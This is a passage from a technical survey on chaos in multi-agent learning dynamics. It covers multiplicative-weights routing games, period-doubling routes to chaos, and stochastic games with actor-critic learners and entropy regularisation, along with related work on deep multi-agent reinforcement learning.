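in units chosen so that $\alpha+\beta=1$. The two costs are equal when $x=\beta$. That split is the Nash equilibrium, and we call it $b$. It doesn't depend on $N$. In the running example below, $\alpha=0.6$ and $\beta=0.4$, so road 1 clogs up faster and carries 40% of the traffic at equilibrium.

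All drivers use the same mixed strategy, so $x$ is both the share on road 1 and each driver's probability of taking it. After each day they learn what both roads cost and apply MWU with learning rate $\epsilon$. The rule is easiest to follow through the odds of taking road 1:

$$\frac{x_{n+1}}{1-x_{n+1}}=\frac{x_n}{1-x_n}\,(1-\epsilon)^{c_1-c_2}.$$

The difference in cost is $\alpha Nx-\beta N(1-x)=N(x-b)$. If we define

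$$a=N\ln\frac{1}{1-\epsilon},$$

the last factor becomes $e^{-a(x_n-b)}$, and solving for $x_{n+1}$ gives

$$x_{n+1}=\frac{x_n}{x_n+(1-x_n)\,e^{a(x_n-b)}}.$$

So the learning rate and the population size matter only through $a$, which sets how strongly drivers react to a given imbalance. Doubling the population has the same effect as doubling $\ln\frac{1}{1-\epsilon}$. Each day the log-odds of road 1 fall by $a(x_n-b)$, which is a simpler way to write the same rule.

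### When the equilibrium stops attracting

Suppose the share is slightly too high, at $b+\delta$. This raises the log-odds above their equilibrium value by about $\delta/(b(1-b))$. The update then lowers them by $a\delta$. Converting back to shares, the next day's deviation is

$$\big[1-a\,b(1-b)\big]\,\delta.$$

The bracket is the slope of the map at equilibrium. For $b=0.4$ it is positive as long as $a$ is below 4.17, and the drivers approach equilibrium from one side. For somewhat larger $a$ it is negative, so they overshoot every day, but each time by less. Once $a$ exceeds

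$$\frac{2}{b(1-b)},$$

the slope is below $-1$ and each overshoot is larger than the error it was meant to correct. For $b=0.4$ the threshold is 8.33. With a learning rate of $\epsilon=0.1$, the drivers reach it when $N$ is about 79.

This calculation only covers starts close to equilibrium. *Family of chaotic maps from game theory* (Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues, 2018) conjectured that below the threshold, every start with some traffic on both roads leads to equilibrium. Bielawski and colleagues later proved this by showing that the map has no two-day cycle below the threshold. If a continuous map of an interval has no such cycle, every trajectory converges to a fixed point.

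Above the threshold, drivers overreact to congestion. If half the drivers take road 1 instead of 40%, then at the threshold each driver cuts the odds of taking it from 1 to about 0.43 overnight, and the share drops to about 30%. Switching would help any one driver if the others stayed put, but they all see the same costs and respond in the same way, so too many move to road 2. The next day, they overreact to the crowding there for the same reason.

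### From a two-day cycle to chaos

At $a=8.96$ the example has a two-day cycle that is easy to check. When road 1's share is 0.2, its odds are 1 to 4. This share is 0.2 below equilibrium, so the update multiplies the odds by $e^{8.96\times0.2}\approx6$, which makes them 3 to 2 and the share 0.6. That is 0.2 above equilibrium, so the next update divides the odds by 6 and the share returns to 0.2. Small errors shrink by about half over each two-day round, so nearby trajectories settle into this cycle.

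The two shares lie equally far from $b$ because the log-odds return to their starting value over a complete cycle. The daily deviations from $b$ must therefore add up to zero, so the average share is $b$.

Raising $a$ further makes the swings wider and then doubles the length of the cycle. For $b=0.4$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, the map gives:

| $a$ | $N$ | Share on road 1 |
|---|---|---|
| below 8.33 | below 79 | settles at 0.4 |
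| 8.96 | 85 | alternates between 0.2 and 0.6 |
| 13.7 | 130 | two-day cycle gives way to a four-day cycle |
| 20.4 | 194 | four-day cycle gives way to an eight-day cycle |
| 27 | 256 | Li-Yorke chaos, alongside an attracting three-day cycle |
| 50 | 475 | Li-Yorke chaos, alongside an attracting five-day cycle |

Chotibut and colleagues compared these doublings with those of the logistic map, where the gap between successive doublings shrinks by a factor that approaches 4.669, known as Feigenbaum's constant. They held $a$ fixed, varied $b$, and found the same factor to four digits. Traffic in this game seems to follow the standard period-doubling route, although this is a numerical observation and not a theorem.

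To prove Li-Yorke chaos, it is enough to show that a three-day cycle exists. After three days, the log-odds have fallen if the three shares add up to more than $3b$, which is 1.2 in the example. If the starting share is between 0.2 and 0.4, road 1 is faster, and if $a$ is large enough, nearly everyone takes it the next day, which already brings the total above 1.2. At $a=27$, a start of 0.25 leads to 0.950, then 0.000007, then 0.248. The share rose on the first day but was below its starting value after the third. By a known theorem on continuous interval maps, there must then be a cycle of exactly three days, which implies Li-Yorke chaos by Li and Yorke's theorem. The same argument works for any $b$ other than one half.

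However, at $a=27$ the trajectory from 0.25 converges to a three-day cycle of about 0.243, 0.957 and almost zero, so this is another case like the logistic map at $r=3.83$.

Slightly weaker reactions produce less orderly behavior. At $a=25$, starts of 0.300 and 0.301 stay close for about a week, but on the twelfth day the shares are roughly 0.71 and 0.38. Twelve days can't rule out an eventual long cycle. There is better evidence of lasting irregularity near $a=31.05$ and $b=0.375$. In their 2026 paper, Bielawski and colleagues looked for values of $a$ and $b$ at which each of the map's two turning points lands on the unstable equilibrium after a few steps. At such values, no cycle is attracting, and typical starts lead to irregular paths that share a long-run distribution. Finding values that almost meet these two conditions would be weak evidence, since tiny changes in $a$ or $b$ can change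 the long-run behavior. They therefore plotted the conditions around the edge of a rectangle in the $(a,b)$ plane and used a topological argument to show that both must hold exactly somewhere inside.

### Equal roads and very strong reactions

If the two roads are identical, so that $b=\tfrac12$, chaos never appears. Above $a=8$, almost every start leads to a two-day cycle, however large $a$ gets. At $a=11$ the share alternates between about 0.1 and 0.9, and at larger values nearly everyone takes the same road and switches to the other the next day. The resulting congestion is very bad for the drivers, even though it is easy to forecast.

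The difference comes from how far the log-odds can move in one day. They can rise by at most $ab$, when road 1 is empty, and fall by at most $a(1-b)$, when it is full. With equal roads these limits are the same, so a day of crowding and a day of recovery can cancel. With $b=0.4$ the largest fall is $0.6a$ and the largest rise is $0.4a$, so after a crowded enough day, road 1 stays almost empty for more than one day. Small differences in how far the log-odds fell then affect when the crowd comes back.

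When the roads are almost equal, the three-day argument works only at very high demand. For $b=0.49$, it starts to work at about $a=348$, which is a demand of about 3,300 at $\epsilon=0.1$. Chaos might begin at lower demand in some other way, but a slight difference between the roads matters less than the theorem implies.

Very strong reactions can also make the traffic regular again. When $a$ is huge, the share is almost always close to 0 or 1, so the log-odds rise by $0.4a$ or fall by $0.6a$ each day. Three rises cancel two falls, so the traffic repeats every five days. At $a=50$ the shares are about 0, 0.01, 1, 0 and 0.99. The same counting explains the $n$-day cycles mentioned earlier for equilibrium shares of $k/n$.

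### Are the steps simply too large?

A sceptic could say that this has little to do with learning in groups. The game has a potential function,

$$\frac{N^2}{2}\big(\alpha x^2+\beta(1-x)^2\big),$$

with a single minimum at the equilibrium. Learners who take small enough steps go down to it, and so do learners in continuous time. On this view the chaos is the same fault as gradient descent with a step size above $2/L$, and the cure is to lower $\epsilon$.

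The diagnosis is correct, since only $a$ matters and a small enough $\epsilon$ always brings it below the threshold. But Chotibut and colleagues reply that no fixed $\epsilon$ is small enough for every population. Even with $\epsilon=2^{-100}$, the system becomes unstable at some demand. In the example that demand would be about $10^{31}$, which is only of mathematical interest, but in practice a learning rate that was safe for a small town may become unsafe as the town grows.

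Drivers could avoid this by lowering $\epsilon$ in proportion to $1/N$, which keeps $a$ constant. Theorists often do the equivalent by rescaling costs so that the worst possible cost equals 1. Chotibut and colleagues object that rescaling only changes the unit of measurement. If the worst case in New York is every driver taking the same road, one unit is a jam that would take hundreds or thousands of hours to clear. Drivers who react to minutes of delay will react more strongly as delays get longer, whatever the unit.

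Another option is a learning rate that shrinks over time, such as $\epsilon=1/\sqrt n$ on day $n$. With a fixed population, $a$ then falls below the threshold eventually, though it can take a very long time. If demand grows as well, it may never happen. In the example, $N=27\sqrt n$ is enough to keep $a$ at 27 or more forever, which means a demand of 2,700 after 10,000 days. (Learning rates that adapt to the costs themselves are a different matter.)

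These theorems don't establish whether real drivers react strongly enough for chaos, which is an empirical question. Bielawski and colleagues cite experiments on human play in which the fitted learning rates were much larger than the usual regret guarantees allow. That makes large steps plausible but doesn't show that $a$ is above 8.33 on any actual pair of roads. Chotibut and colleagues also cite simulations of 20 mobile devices choosing among three wireless networks, in which MWU and a variant that uses only the costs of its own choices failed to reach equilibrium. The researchers who ran the simulations attributed the variant's poor performance to slow stabilisation, which is not the same as chaos.

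### More roads and fewer drivers

With more than two roads, Chotibut and colleagues found chaos by reducing the problem to the two-road map. If three identical roads start with equal traffic on the first two, MWU keeps the traffic on those two equal, so the pair behaves like one road with an equilibrium share of two thirds. Because that share isn't one half, the drivers become Li-Yorke chaotic at high demand. The same grouping works for any number of roads with proportional costs, except two identical roads. The proof is limited, though, because the chaotic trajectories it finds all lie on a line within a larger space of possible traffic patterns, and a small imbalance between the first two roads would take the drivers off that line.

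When costs are steeper, the instability starts at lower demand. If cost rises with the $p$-th power of the load on both roads, $a$ grows as $N^p$, so doubling the demand quadruples $a$ when costs are quadratic. High demand again leads to Li-Yorke chaos unless the two cost functions are identical.

The continuum of drivers is also a convenient assumption, since real populations are finite. For $N$ drivers who each add one unit of traffic, MWU gives the same map with $N-1$ in place of $N$, but only if all the drivers start with identical mixed strategies and learn from expected costs. Chotibut and colleagues acknowledge that identical starting strategies are not typical.

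The assumption can matter a lot in the two-driver game. *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games* (2017) established Li-Yorke chaos for one version of the game, and the 2018 paper extended the result to all versions in which both drivers mix at the symmetric equilibrium and that equilibrium isn't an even split. In both cases the two drivers start with the same strategy and stay identical forever. But the game has two other equilibria, in which one driver always takes road 1 and the other always takes road 2. The 2018 paper shows that both attract nearby starts at any learning rate. So two drivers whose starting strategies differ enough will settle on different roads, even when $a$ is large enough for identical drivers to behave chaotically.

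### Other penalties and mixed populations

The 2021 paper by Bielawski and colleagues replaced MWU with a wide range of FTRL rules. If $r(x)$ is the penalty that keeps the strategy mixed, the update is

$$r'(x_{n+1})=r'(x_n)-a(x_n-b).$$

For MWU, $r'$ is the log-odds. Other penalties replace the log-odds with a different scale, and the equilibrium loses stability at $a=2r''(b)$. For $b=0.4$, this threshold is 18.1 with the log-barrier penalty $-\ln x-\ln(1-x)$, compared with 8.33 for MWU. Chaos still occurs at large enough $a$ unless $b=\tfrac12$. This result holds for symmetric penalties that become infinitely steep near zero probability, so it does not cover the common squared penalty $x^2+(1-x)^2$.

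For one of these rules, a local stability test can miss chaos. The rule adds a second term to the MWU penalty, and when $b=0.61$ its equilibrium is locally stable for $a$ below about 3.283. At $a=3.25$ the equilibrium therefore attracts nearby starts, but the map also has a six-day cycle and is Li-Yorke chaotic. In simulations, chaos away from the equilibrium began at about $a=3.15$. Drivers who start near equilibrium converge, while others can keep swinging between the roads indefinitely. This can't happen under plain MWU, because a stable equilibrium attracts every start with traffic on both roads.

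Real drivers also differ from each other. Bielawski and colleagues' 2025 paper gave each type of driver its own starting strategy and reaction strength $a_i$. Even with infinitely many types, a single number determines the state of the whole system, because all drivers see the same total share $X$. Each day the log-odds of type $i$ fall by $a_i(X-b)$, so their cumulative fall is $a_i$ times a running total of $X-b$ that is the same for every type.

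The traffic converges from every starting point if every $a_i$ is below 8. If $b\ne\tfrac12$ and all types react strongly enough, it becomes Li-Yorke chaotic. Simulations with two types and with 999 types both showed irregular behaviour. There are usually infinitely many equilibria, because many combinations of strategies produce the same total share. Even when the drivers settle down, who ends up where depends on their starting strategies.

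The theorems don't cover the case where some drivers react strongly and others hardly at all. Close to an equilibrium, the slope is 1 minus the average of $a_ix_i(1-x_i)$ over the population. Suppose half the drivers have $a_i=12$, the other half barely react, and everyone mixes evenly. The average is about 1.5, so the slope is about $-0.5$ and the equilibrium is stable. If all the drivers had $a_i=12$, they would swing back and forth. A large enough group of slow learners can steady a fast one, at least near equilibrium.

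A related problem arises when forecasts influence what they are meant to predict, as when a published traffic forecast changes where people drive. Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, studied several forecasters who keep revising their predictions of an outcome that those predictions influence. They proved that the predictions converge under certain conditions, and showed that they can become chaotic if the forecasters update too aggressively.

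### Drivers who remember risk

Metaxas and Sapsis (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Learning in Population Games under Extreme Events*, added a rare disaster, such as a serious accident, that can affect road 1. The drivers share a belief $q$ about how likely it is, and it enters the MWU map as an additional cost:

$$x_{n+1}=\frac{x_n}{x_n+(1-x_n)\,e^{a(x_n-b+cq_n)}},\qquad q_{n+1}=(1-k)q_n+k(p_0+p_1x_n).$$

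Here $c$ measures how bad the disaster would be, and $p_0+p_1x_n$ is the risk signal, which rises with traffic on road 1. When $k$ is small, the drivers revise their belief slowly. The state now has two dimensions, so the system can behave in ways that the original map can't.

In Metaxas and Sapsis's numerical study, the period-doubling route to chaos still occurred. But the traffic could also settle into quasiperiodic motion, and a stable equilibrium could coexist with periodic or chaotic attractors. Local stability therefore doesn't guarantee convergence here either, even though the drivers use ordinary MWU weights. At large learning rates the model became periodic. Metaxas and Sapsis contrast this sharply with the one-dimensional map, but the contrast is weaker than they suggest, because that map also returns to a regular cycle when $b$ is a fraction and $a$ is large enough.

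### Drivers who copy each other

People may also choose by comparing notes instead of keeping weights. In pairwise proportional imitation, a driver meets another at random and, if the other's road was better, switches to it with a probability proportional to the difference in payoff. Bielawski, Cholewa and Falniowski (2024), in *The Emergence of Chaos in Population Game Dynamics Induced by Comparisons*, studied rules of this kind in two-action games where it pays to do the opposite of one's partner, much as it pays to take the emptier road. If $\delta$ is the time between updates, $K$ the strength of the payoffs and $p$ the equilibrium share, imitation gives

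$$x_{n+1}=x_n-\delta K\,x_n(1-x_n)(x_n-p).$$

The slope at equilibrium is $1-\delta K\,p(1-p)$, as in the routing map with $\delta K$ in place of $a$. Further from equilibrium, the two rules differ. When the roads are equal ($p=\tfrac12$), MWU produces nothing more complex than a two-day cycle. Imitation with $\delta K=16$ becomes $u\mapsto4u^3-3u$, where $u=2x-1$. This is a textbook chaotic map, in which small gaps between trajectories from typical starts triple at each step on average. Whether equal roads prevent chaos therefore depends on the learning rule.

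The 2024 paper proves that when the two actions offer similar gains, imitation rules always become chaotic if the gaps between updates are long enough. For every game of this type, it also constructs two chaotic rules, one in which agents copy others and one in which they consider the alternatives directly. The researchers concede that these rules can look artificial, so they also show that a slightly altered version of pairwise imitation is enough to produce chaos.

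MWU, pairwise imitation and an older biological model of competition between types within a species all approach replicator dynamics as their steps shrink. These continuous-time dynamics converge in two-action congestion games, but Falniowski and Mertikopoulos found that with finite steps, pairwise imitation can become Li-Yorke chaotic while the biological model still converges to the Nash equilibrium. Proving that the continuous-time limit is stable therefore doesn't establish how a particular step-by-step rule will behave.

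## How does sensitivity to starting conditions arise in reinforcement learning?

The games so far repeat the same round forever. In reinforcement learning, an action can change the situation the agents face next, so they have to learn what an action leads to as well as its immediate reward. In one small example, agents that ignore future rewards cycle regularly around an equilibrium, while agents that give future rewards a lot of weight become chaotic.

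### States, delayed rewards and estimates

A stochastic game has several states, each with its own payoffs, and the agents' actions influence which state comes next. These game states are different from the state of the learning dynamics, which is still the list of all the agents' probabilities. One example is a version of matching pennies with two game states, A and B. In A, Player 1 gets a point if the coins match and Player 2 gets it if they differ. In B, the players swap roles. The game changes state whenever Player 1 shows heads and otherwise stays put. Barfuss, Donges and Kurths (2018), in *Deterministic limit of temporal difference reinforcement learning for stochastic games*, compare this game to penalty kicks in which the goalkeeper and the kicker sometimes change places.

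A strategy, called a policy in reinforcement learning, now specifies a probability for each action in each state. In this game, four numbers describe both players' policies. Player 1 shows heads with probability $x_A$ in state A and $x_B$ in state B, and Player 2 does so with probabilities $y_A$ and $y_B$.

Agents also have to weigh later rewards against immediate ones. They multiply the value of a reward $k$ rounds away by $\gamma^k$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. A reward five rounds away counts 3% as much as an immediate one at $\gamma=0.5$ and 77% as much at $\gamma=0.95$. At $\gamma=0$, only the current round matters.

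The agents don't know the rules or the payoffs, so they have to learn from the rounds they happen to play. An actor-critic agent does this in two parts. The critic keeps an estimate $\tilde Q(s,a)$ of the total discounted reward from choosing action $a$ in state $s$ and following the current policy afterwards. After each round it corrects the estimate for the action it just took:

$$\tilde Q(s,a)\leftarrow\tilde Q(s,a)+\alpha_Q\big[r+\gamma\tilde V(s')-\tilde Q(s,a)\big]$$

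$r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the next state, and $\tilde V(s')$ is the average of the estimates at $s'$, weighted by the policy. Suppose the current estimate is 5, $r=1$, $\tilde V(s')=6$, and $\gamma=0.9$. The reward plus the discounted value of the next state is $1+0.9\times6=6.4$, so with $\alpha_Q=0.01$ the estimate moves from 5 to 5.014. The actor then updates the policy by MWU with learning rate $\alpha_X$, using these estimates in place of payoffs.

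### Taking out the noise

Chance affects every step of this algorithm, because the estimates depend on which actions the agents draw. To get equations they could analyse, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games*, made the actor much slower than the critic. Their simulations of matching pennies used $\alpha_Q=10^{-2}$ and $\alpha_X=10^{-7}$. The policies then hardly change while the critic averages over thousands of rounds, so its estimates get close to the true values $Q(s,a)$ and $V(s)$ under the current policies. Putting the true values into the actor's rule gives

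$$\dot X(s,a)=\alpha_X\,X(s,a)\,\big[Q(s,a)-V(s)\big],$$

which is replicator dynamics again, with one copy for each agent in each state.

Barfuss and colleagues had earlier separated the two speeds by having agents play a batch of rounds with fixed policies, average what they learned and update once. As the batch size goes to infinity, the noise disappears but the updates do not shrink to zero. With either method, the equations describe agents that gather a huge amount of experience before changing their behaviour. In Geng and colleagues' simulations, where time is rescaled by $\alpha_X$, one unit of time is $1/\alpha_X$, or ten million rounds.

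### How caring about the future couples the states

For Player 1 in state A, the advantage of heads over tails is

$$D_A=(2y_A-1)+\gamma\,(V_B-V_A).$$

The first term is the immediate gain. The second appears because heads leads to B, while tails keeps the game in A. If $r_A$ and $r_B$ are Player 1's expected rewards per round in the two states, solving for the values gives

$$V_B-V_A=\frac{r_B-r_A}{1-\gamma+\gamma(x_A+x_B)}.$$

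Geng and colleagues started their agents at $x_A=0.62$, $x_B=0.92$, $y_A=0.23$ and $y_B=0.87$. Player 1 then expects 0.44 points per round in A but 0.19 in B. Heads in A has an immediate disadvantage of 0.54, and at $\gamma=0.95$ the move to the worse state adds another 0.15. If Player 2 changes $y_B$, the value of B to Player 1 changes, and so does Player 1's behaviour in A. Player 2 responds in A, which in turn affects Player 1's behaviour in B.

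The coupling gets stronger as the players look further ahead, especially when Player 1 rarely shows heads and the game stays in one state for a long time. With $x_A+x_B=0.1$, a difference of 0.1 between $r_A$ and $r_B$ changes the advantage of heads by 0.09 at $\gamma=0.5$ and by 0.66 at $\gamma=0.95$.

At $\gamma=0$ the game splits into two uncoupled games of ordinary matching pennies, and the players' probabilities follow a closed curve in each. Each game has only two dimensions, which is too few for chaos in continuous time. For any larger $\gamma$ the four probabilities form a single system, which makes chaos possible, much as a third action does in rock-paper-scissors.

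At $\gamma=0.5$ the simulated path became more intricate, in a pattern that Geng and colleagues describe as quasiperiodic, but the noise-free equations still predicted it well. At $\gamma=0.95$ the simulation and the equations agreed at first and then diverged. Noise alone might have caused that, so the researchers ran the noise-free equations from the original starting point, with 0.001 added to all four probabilities, and with 0.001 subtracted from them. The three trajectories separated. The largest Lyapunov exponent was close to zero over much of the range of discount factors and became positive at the high end.

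These exponents all come from a single starting point. Trajectories from other starting points in this game might well be regular at $\gamma=0.95$, since regular and chaotic trajectories lie side by side in zero-sum rock-paper-scissors, which also preserves volume.

Geng and colleagues also proved a conservation law for stochastic games with any number of agents, states and actions. The learning dynamics preserve volume measured in log ratios of action probabilities and weighted by $\det(I-\gamma T)$, where $T$ is the matrix of transition probabilities between states under the current policies. In two-state matching pennies, this weight is $1-\gamma$ times the denominator above. At $\gamma=0.95$, the unweighted volume of a cloud of starting policies can therefore change by a factor of at most 39, however long the agents play. Nearby policies can still separate exponentially, as in rock-paper-scissors.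 No equilibrium in which every action has positive probability can attract all nearby starts, because the volume of a cloud around it would have to shrink to zero.

### What a reward for randomness does

Many practical algorithms pay agents a bonus for keeping their policies random. Entropy regularisation adds $\eta H$ to the agent's objective, where $H=-\sum_a p_a\ln p_a$ is largest when all actions are equally likely. With two actions, if $z$ is the log-odds of heads and $D$ its advantage, the learning dynamics become

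$$\dot z=D-\eta z.$$

The last term makes an old advantage lose its influence over a time of about $1/\eta$, so an agent keeps a strong preference only if the preferred action remains better. Without it, the log-odds would keep adding up past advantages without forgetting any. The term has the same form as the forgetting term that Sato and Crutchfield derived from reinforcement learning in games with a single state.

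With $N$ agents, $K$ game states and $M$ actions, the bonus lowers the rate at which volume grows around any point by

$$NK(M-1)\,\eta.$$

In original rounds of play, this rate also has to be multiplied by $\alpha_X$. Two-state matching pennies has $N=K=M=2$, so the reduction is $4\eta$.

A system can shrink volume and still be chaotic, as Sato and Crutchfield's chaotic attractor shows. Geng and colleagues therefore prove a separate condition for stability. An equilibrium attracts nearby starting points exponentially fast if and only if $\eta$ is larger than the real part of every eigenvalue of the matrix of derivatives of $D$ at that point. In two-state matching pennies, the eigenvalues at the even mix are $\pm i/2$ for every discount factor. Their real parts are zero, so any positive $\eta$ is enough. With $\eta=0.1$, a small error shrinks by about 70% each time the players circle the equilibrium.

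This condition only covers starts near the equilibrium, so the evidence for starts further away comes from simulations. At $\gamma=0.95$ and $\eta=0.1$, ten trajectories from randomly chosen policies all spiralled in to the even mix, and the Lyapunov exponent was negative at every discount factor tested.

The same effect helps explain a difference that Barfuss and colleagues found in this game between actor-critic learners and Q-learners, which have no separate actor. Like Sato and Crutchfield's agents, Q-learners choose each action with probability proportional to $e^{\beta\times\text{estimate}}$ and gradually forget old rewards. In the noise-free equations, this works like an entropy weight of $1/\beta$, which was 0.2 in most of Barfuss and colleagues' experiments.

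With a learning rate of 0.02, the Q-learners settled at the even mix at both $\gamma=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.9$. With a learning rate of 0.8 and $\gamma=0.1$, they entered a four-step cycle. The actor-critic learners, whose old advantages don't fade, appeared chaotic even at a learning rate of 0.02 and $\gamma=0.1$. This seems surprising given the near-zero exponents that Geng and colleagues found over much of the range of discount factors. Finite steps may explain the difference, since they push MWU players away from equilibrium even in ordinary matching pennies.

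### Cooperation that depends on the start

Geng and colleagues' second game is a prisoner's dilemma in which the agents can ruin their environment. In the prosperous state, an agent that cooperates loses 1 point and the other agent gains 5. If both cooperate, the state stays prosperous. If either defects, the game moves to a degraded state, where both earn nothing and the environment has only a 5% chance of recovering each round.

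At $\gamma=0.9$ and $\eta=0.5$ the game is multistable, with two attractors. From about half of all starting policies, the agents learn to cooperate almost always. From the rest, they end up mostly defecting, with a cooperation rate of about 13%, found by solving the equilibrium condition for these payoffs. The agents settle down in either case.

At $\eta=1.5$ the defecting attractor is gone, and every start in which both actions have positive probability leads to cooperation. More exploration makes agents less committed to defecting, which keeps the environment prosperous for longer and so makes cooperating more valuable. But it also weakens a strong preference for cooperation. By the same equilibrium condition, there is a second stable outcome at $\eta=3$, in which the agents cooperate only about half the time, and at $\eta=5.5$ it is the only one left. Increasing exploration therefore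 doesn't steadily improve outcomes or steadily reduce their dependence on the start.

### Players who remember the last round

A game can have several states even if nothing in the environment changes. If players remember the previous round, they can respond differently to each of its possible outcomes. Matching pennies has four outcomes, so each player has four probabilities of showing heads, and the learning dynamics have eight dimensions instead of two. With a memory of three rounds, each player would have 64 probabilities.

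Fujimoto, Ariu and Abe (2023), in *Learning in Multi-Memory Games Triggers Complex Dynamics Diverging from Nash Equilibrium*, proved that in two-action zero-sum games where the players need to mix and can remember one round, the only Nash equilibrium is for both to ignore their memory and mix as they would without it. Memory still affects learning. Close to equilibrium, the players at first circle it separately in each of the four memory states, but weaker terms, which are products of two deviations from equilibrium, couple the states. A similar product appears in two-state matching pennies, where $r_A$ differs from one half by $2(x_A-\tfrac12)(y_A-\tfrac12)$.

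Unlike players without memory, those with memory drifted away from the equilibrium in the simulations and spent longer and longer near the edges.

To test sensitivity, Fujimoto and colleagues set both players' starting probabilities to 0.8 in all four memory states, then changed one of Player 1's to 0.801 and ran the simulation again. The two runs stayed close until about time 320, then separated, and the players' behaviour became completely different between times 360 and 420. The gap typically grew while strategies were near the edges. Fujimoto and colleagues call the behaviour "chaos-like" and don't report a Lyapunov exponent. Since the players stay near the edges for longer and longer, it isn't clear that the gap would keep growing exponentially on average.

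### Why two training runs differ

Training the same agents twice may give different results because of sampling noise, multistability or chaos. With sampling noise, the agents draw different actions in each run. With multistability, they start on different sides of a boundary between two attractors. With chaos, the learning dynamics amplify any difference between the runs, however small.

The clearest way to test why two learning runs end up different is to remove the noise and repeat them from slightly different starting points, as Geng and colleagues did. If the gap between the runs closes, noise caused the original difference. If the gap remains but each run settles, there are several attractors. If both runs keep moving irregularly and the gap grows exponentially until it is as large as the range of motion allows, the system is probably chaotic, provided the runs are long enough to outlast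 any transient.

Another way to tell chaos from multiple non-chaotic attractors is to perturb the agents slightly once they seem to have settled. The perturbation grows from almost anywhere on a chaotic attractor, whereas with several non-chaotic attractors, a small enough perturbation dies away unless the agents are next to a boundary between basins of attraction.

These tests are harder when researchers can't write down noise-free equations, but they can reduce the noise by increasing the batch size. If the learning dynamics are stable, the spread between runs shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the batch size. If the exponent $\lambda$ is positive, larger batches mostly delay the runs' separation, and reducing the noise tenfold delays it by only about $\ln(10)/\lambda$. Starting two runs with the same random seed also helps, but only partly. If two policies differ by 0.001,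 the same random numbers will still produce a different action about once in a thousand draws, and the runs then gather different experience.

The causes can also combine. Noise can move agents from one attractor to another, and Barfuss and colleagues cite earlier work in which noise creates oscillations that the noise-free equations don't produce. A model without noise may therefore fail to reproduce the behaviour being studied.

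### Deep networks

In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network estimates the values or chooses the actions, so the learning dynamics can have thousands of dimensions or more. In *An Agent-Centric Dynamical Systems Perspective on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi (2025) measured the behaviour of such agents without removing the noise. They trained independent deep Q-networks, in which each agent has its own network, on four two-player games and on a task in which three agents must spread out over a set of landmarks.

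To estimate the Lyapunov exponent, they found moments in a run when the agents' parameters were nearly the same and measured how quickly the paths from those moments separated. They also estimated the dimension of the set where the agents ended up, which is 0 for a point and 1 for a loop. A dimension above 1 that isn't a whole number can be a sign of chaos. Only matching pennies gave a clearly positive exponent, $0.039\pm0.002$ over eight random seeds, with a dimension of $1.154\pm0.075$. The exponent was about zero in the other four settings.

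Rudd-Jones and colleagues take the matching pennies result as a sign of cycling, although they also list a positive exponent as evidence of chaos. Cycling seems the right reading because it is more cautious. Learning paths that start from nearly equal parameters will separate if the agents then draw different actions, even when the underlying dynamics are stable. The narrow confidence interval shows that the estimate of the exponent is repeatable, but it doesn't rule out noise as the cause. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents that explored by occasionally choosing a random action ended up at one of two fixed points, which looks more like multistability than chaos.

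A higher discount factor made the agents in ordinary matching pennies cycle less, the opposite of what happened in the two-state game. The two results are compatible because, with only one game state, the future is worth the same after heads as after tails, so valuing it more gives the agents no reason to prefer either. The discount factor must instead affect how the networks learn their estimates. Setting the final exploration rate to zero also brought the agents to a fixed point, while a small positive rate produced cycles. So exploration through occasional random actions doesn't have the same effect as an entropy bonus.

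### Chaos in the environment

The environment can also be chaotic even when the agent's policy is fixed, for example when the agent controls a turbulent flow. *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (2026) uses the Lyapunov time, $1/\lambda$, as the horizon beyond which forecasts of the environment become useless. Here $\lambda$ measures how fast environment states separate per time step, whereas chaos in learning concerns how fast policies separate per update.

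The environment's chaos can make learning harder. Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023), in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, compared the growth of a small error, $e^{\lambda t}$, with the discount $\gamma^t$. If $\lambda<-\ln\gamma$, discounting wins, and a small change in the start has a proportionally small effect on the total cost. If $\lambda>-\ln\gamma$, they could guarantee only that a change of size $\delta$ has an effect of at most order

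$$\delta^{\,-\ln\gamma/\lambda},$$

and the exponent is now below 1. In other words, the agent cares about costs that lie beyond its Lyapunov time. At $\gamma=0.99$ this happens once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.01 per step.

One of their examples shows that the effect can be this large. A number $s$ between −1 and 1 is multiplied by a constant at each step until it reaches one of the limits, and the agent receives a penalty of $|s|$ per step. Suppose the policy doubles $s$ and $\gamma=0.9$. The total discounted penalty is 0 from a start at exactly 0, but 3.93 from 0.001 and still 1.38 from 0.000001. So the total penalty has no finite slope at 0. This system isn't chaotic, because only one starting point is sensitive and every other start ends at a limit. In a chaotic environment nearly every start can be sensitive, and Wang and colleagues show that the training objective can then be fractal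 as a function of the policy's parameters. Such an objective would have no slope for policy gradient methods to follow when improving the policy.

Their theorems concern deterministic policies and an infinite horizon. If the environment is smooth and the horizon is finite, the slope exists, though it can be enormous. It also exists in games with finitely many states, including two-state matching pennies. Each agent's value in that game changes smoothly with the policies, so the chaos that Geng and colleagues found there must come from the agents' updates.

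To distinguish chaos in the environment from chaos in learning, researchers can freeze the policies and slightly change the environment's state. If the original and altered trajectories separate exponentially, the environment is sensitive to starting conditions even when no agent is learning. A single learner in such an environment may have an erratic training curve even with very large batches, because averaging reduces sampling error but doesn't smooth a jagged objective.

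## How common is chaos across games?

Researchers chose rock-paper-scissors and the two-road game because these games are simple enough to analyse, so chaos in them is weak evidence about games in general. Several groups have instead drawn games at random and simulated learning in each. Chaos is common in large random games where the players have partly opposed interests and long memories. It is much less clear how well random games represent real ones.

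To generate a random game, a computer draws each player's payoff for every combination of actions, usually from a normal distribution. The payoffs stay fixed while simulated players learn, and researchers record whether the strategies settle, cycle or keep moving irregularly. They repeat this for many games and starting points. In two-player games, a parameter $\Gamma$ sets the correlation between the players' payoffs. At $\Gamma=-1$ the game is zero-sum, at $\Gamma=0$ the payoffs are unrelated, and at $\Gamma=1$ they are identical. The ecologist Robert May used the same approach in the 1970s and found that large random ecosystems tend to be unstable.

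### Two players with fifty actions

Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, simulated two players with 50 actions each, so the state has 98 dimensions. The players used a form of experience-weighted attraction (EWA), a learning rule that economists have fitted to experiments with people. Each player keeps a score, called an attraction, for every action:

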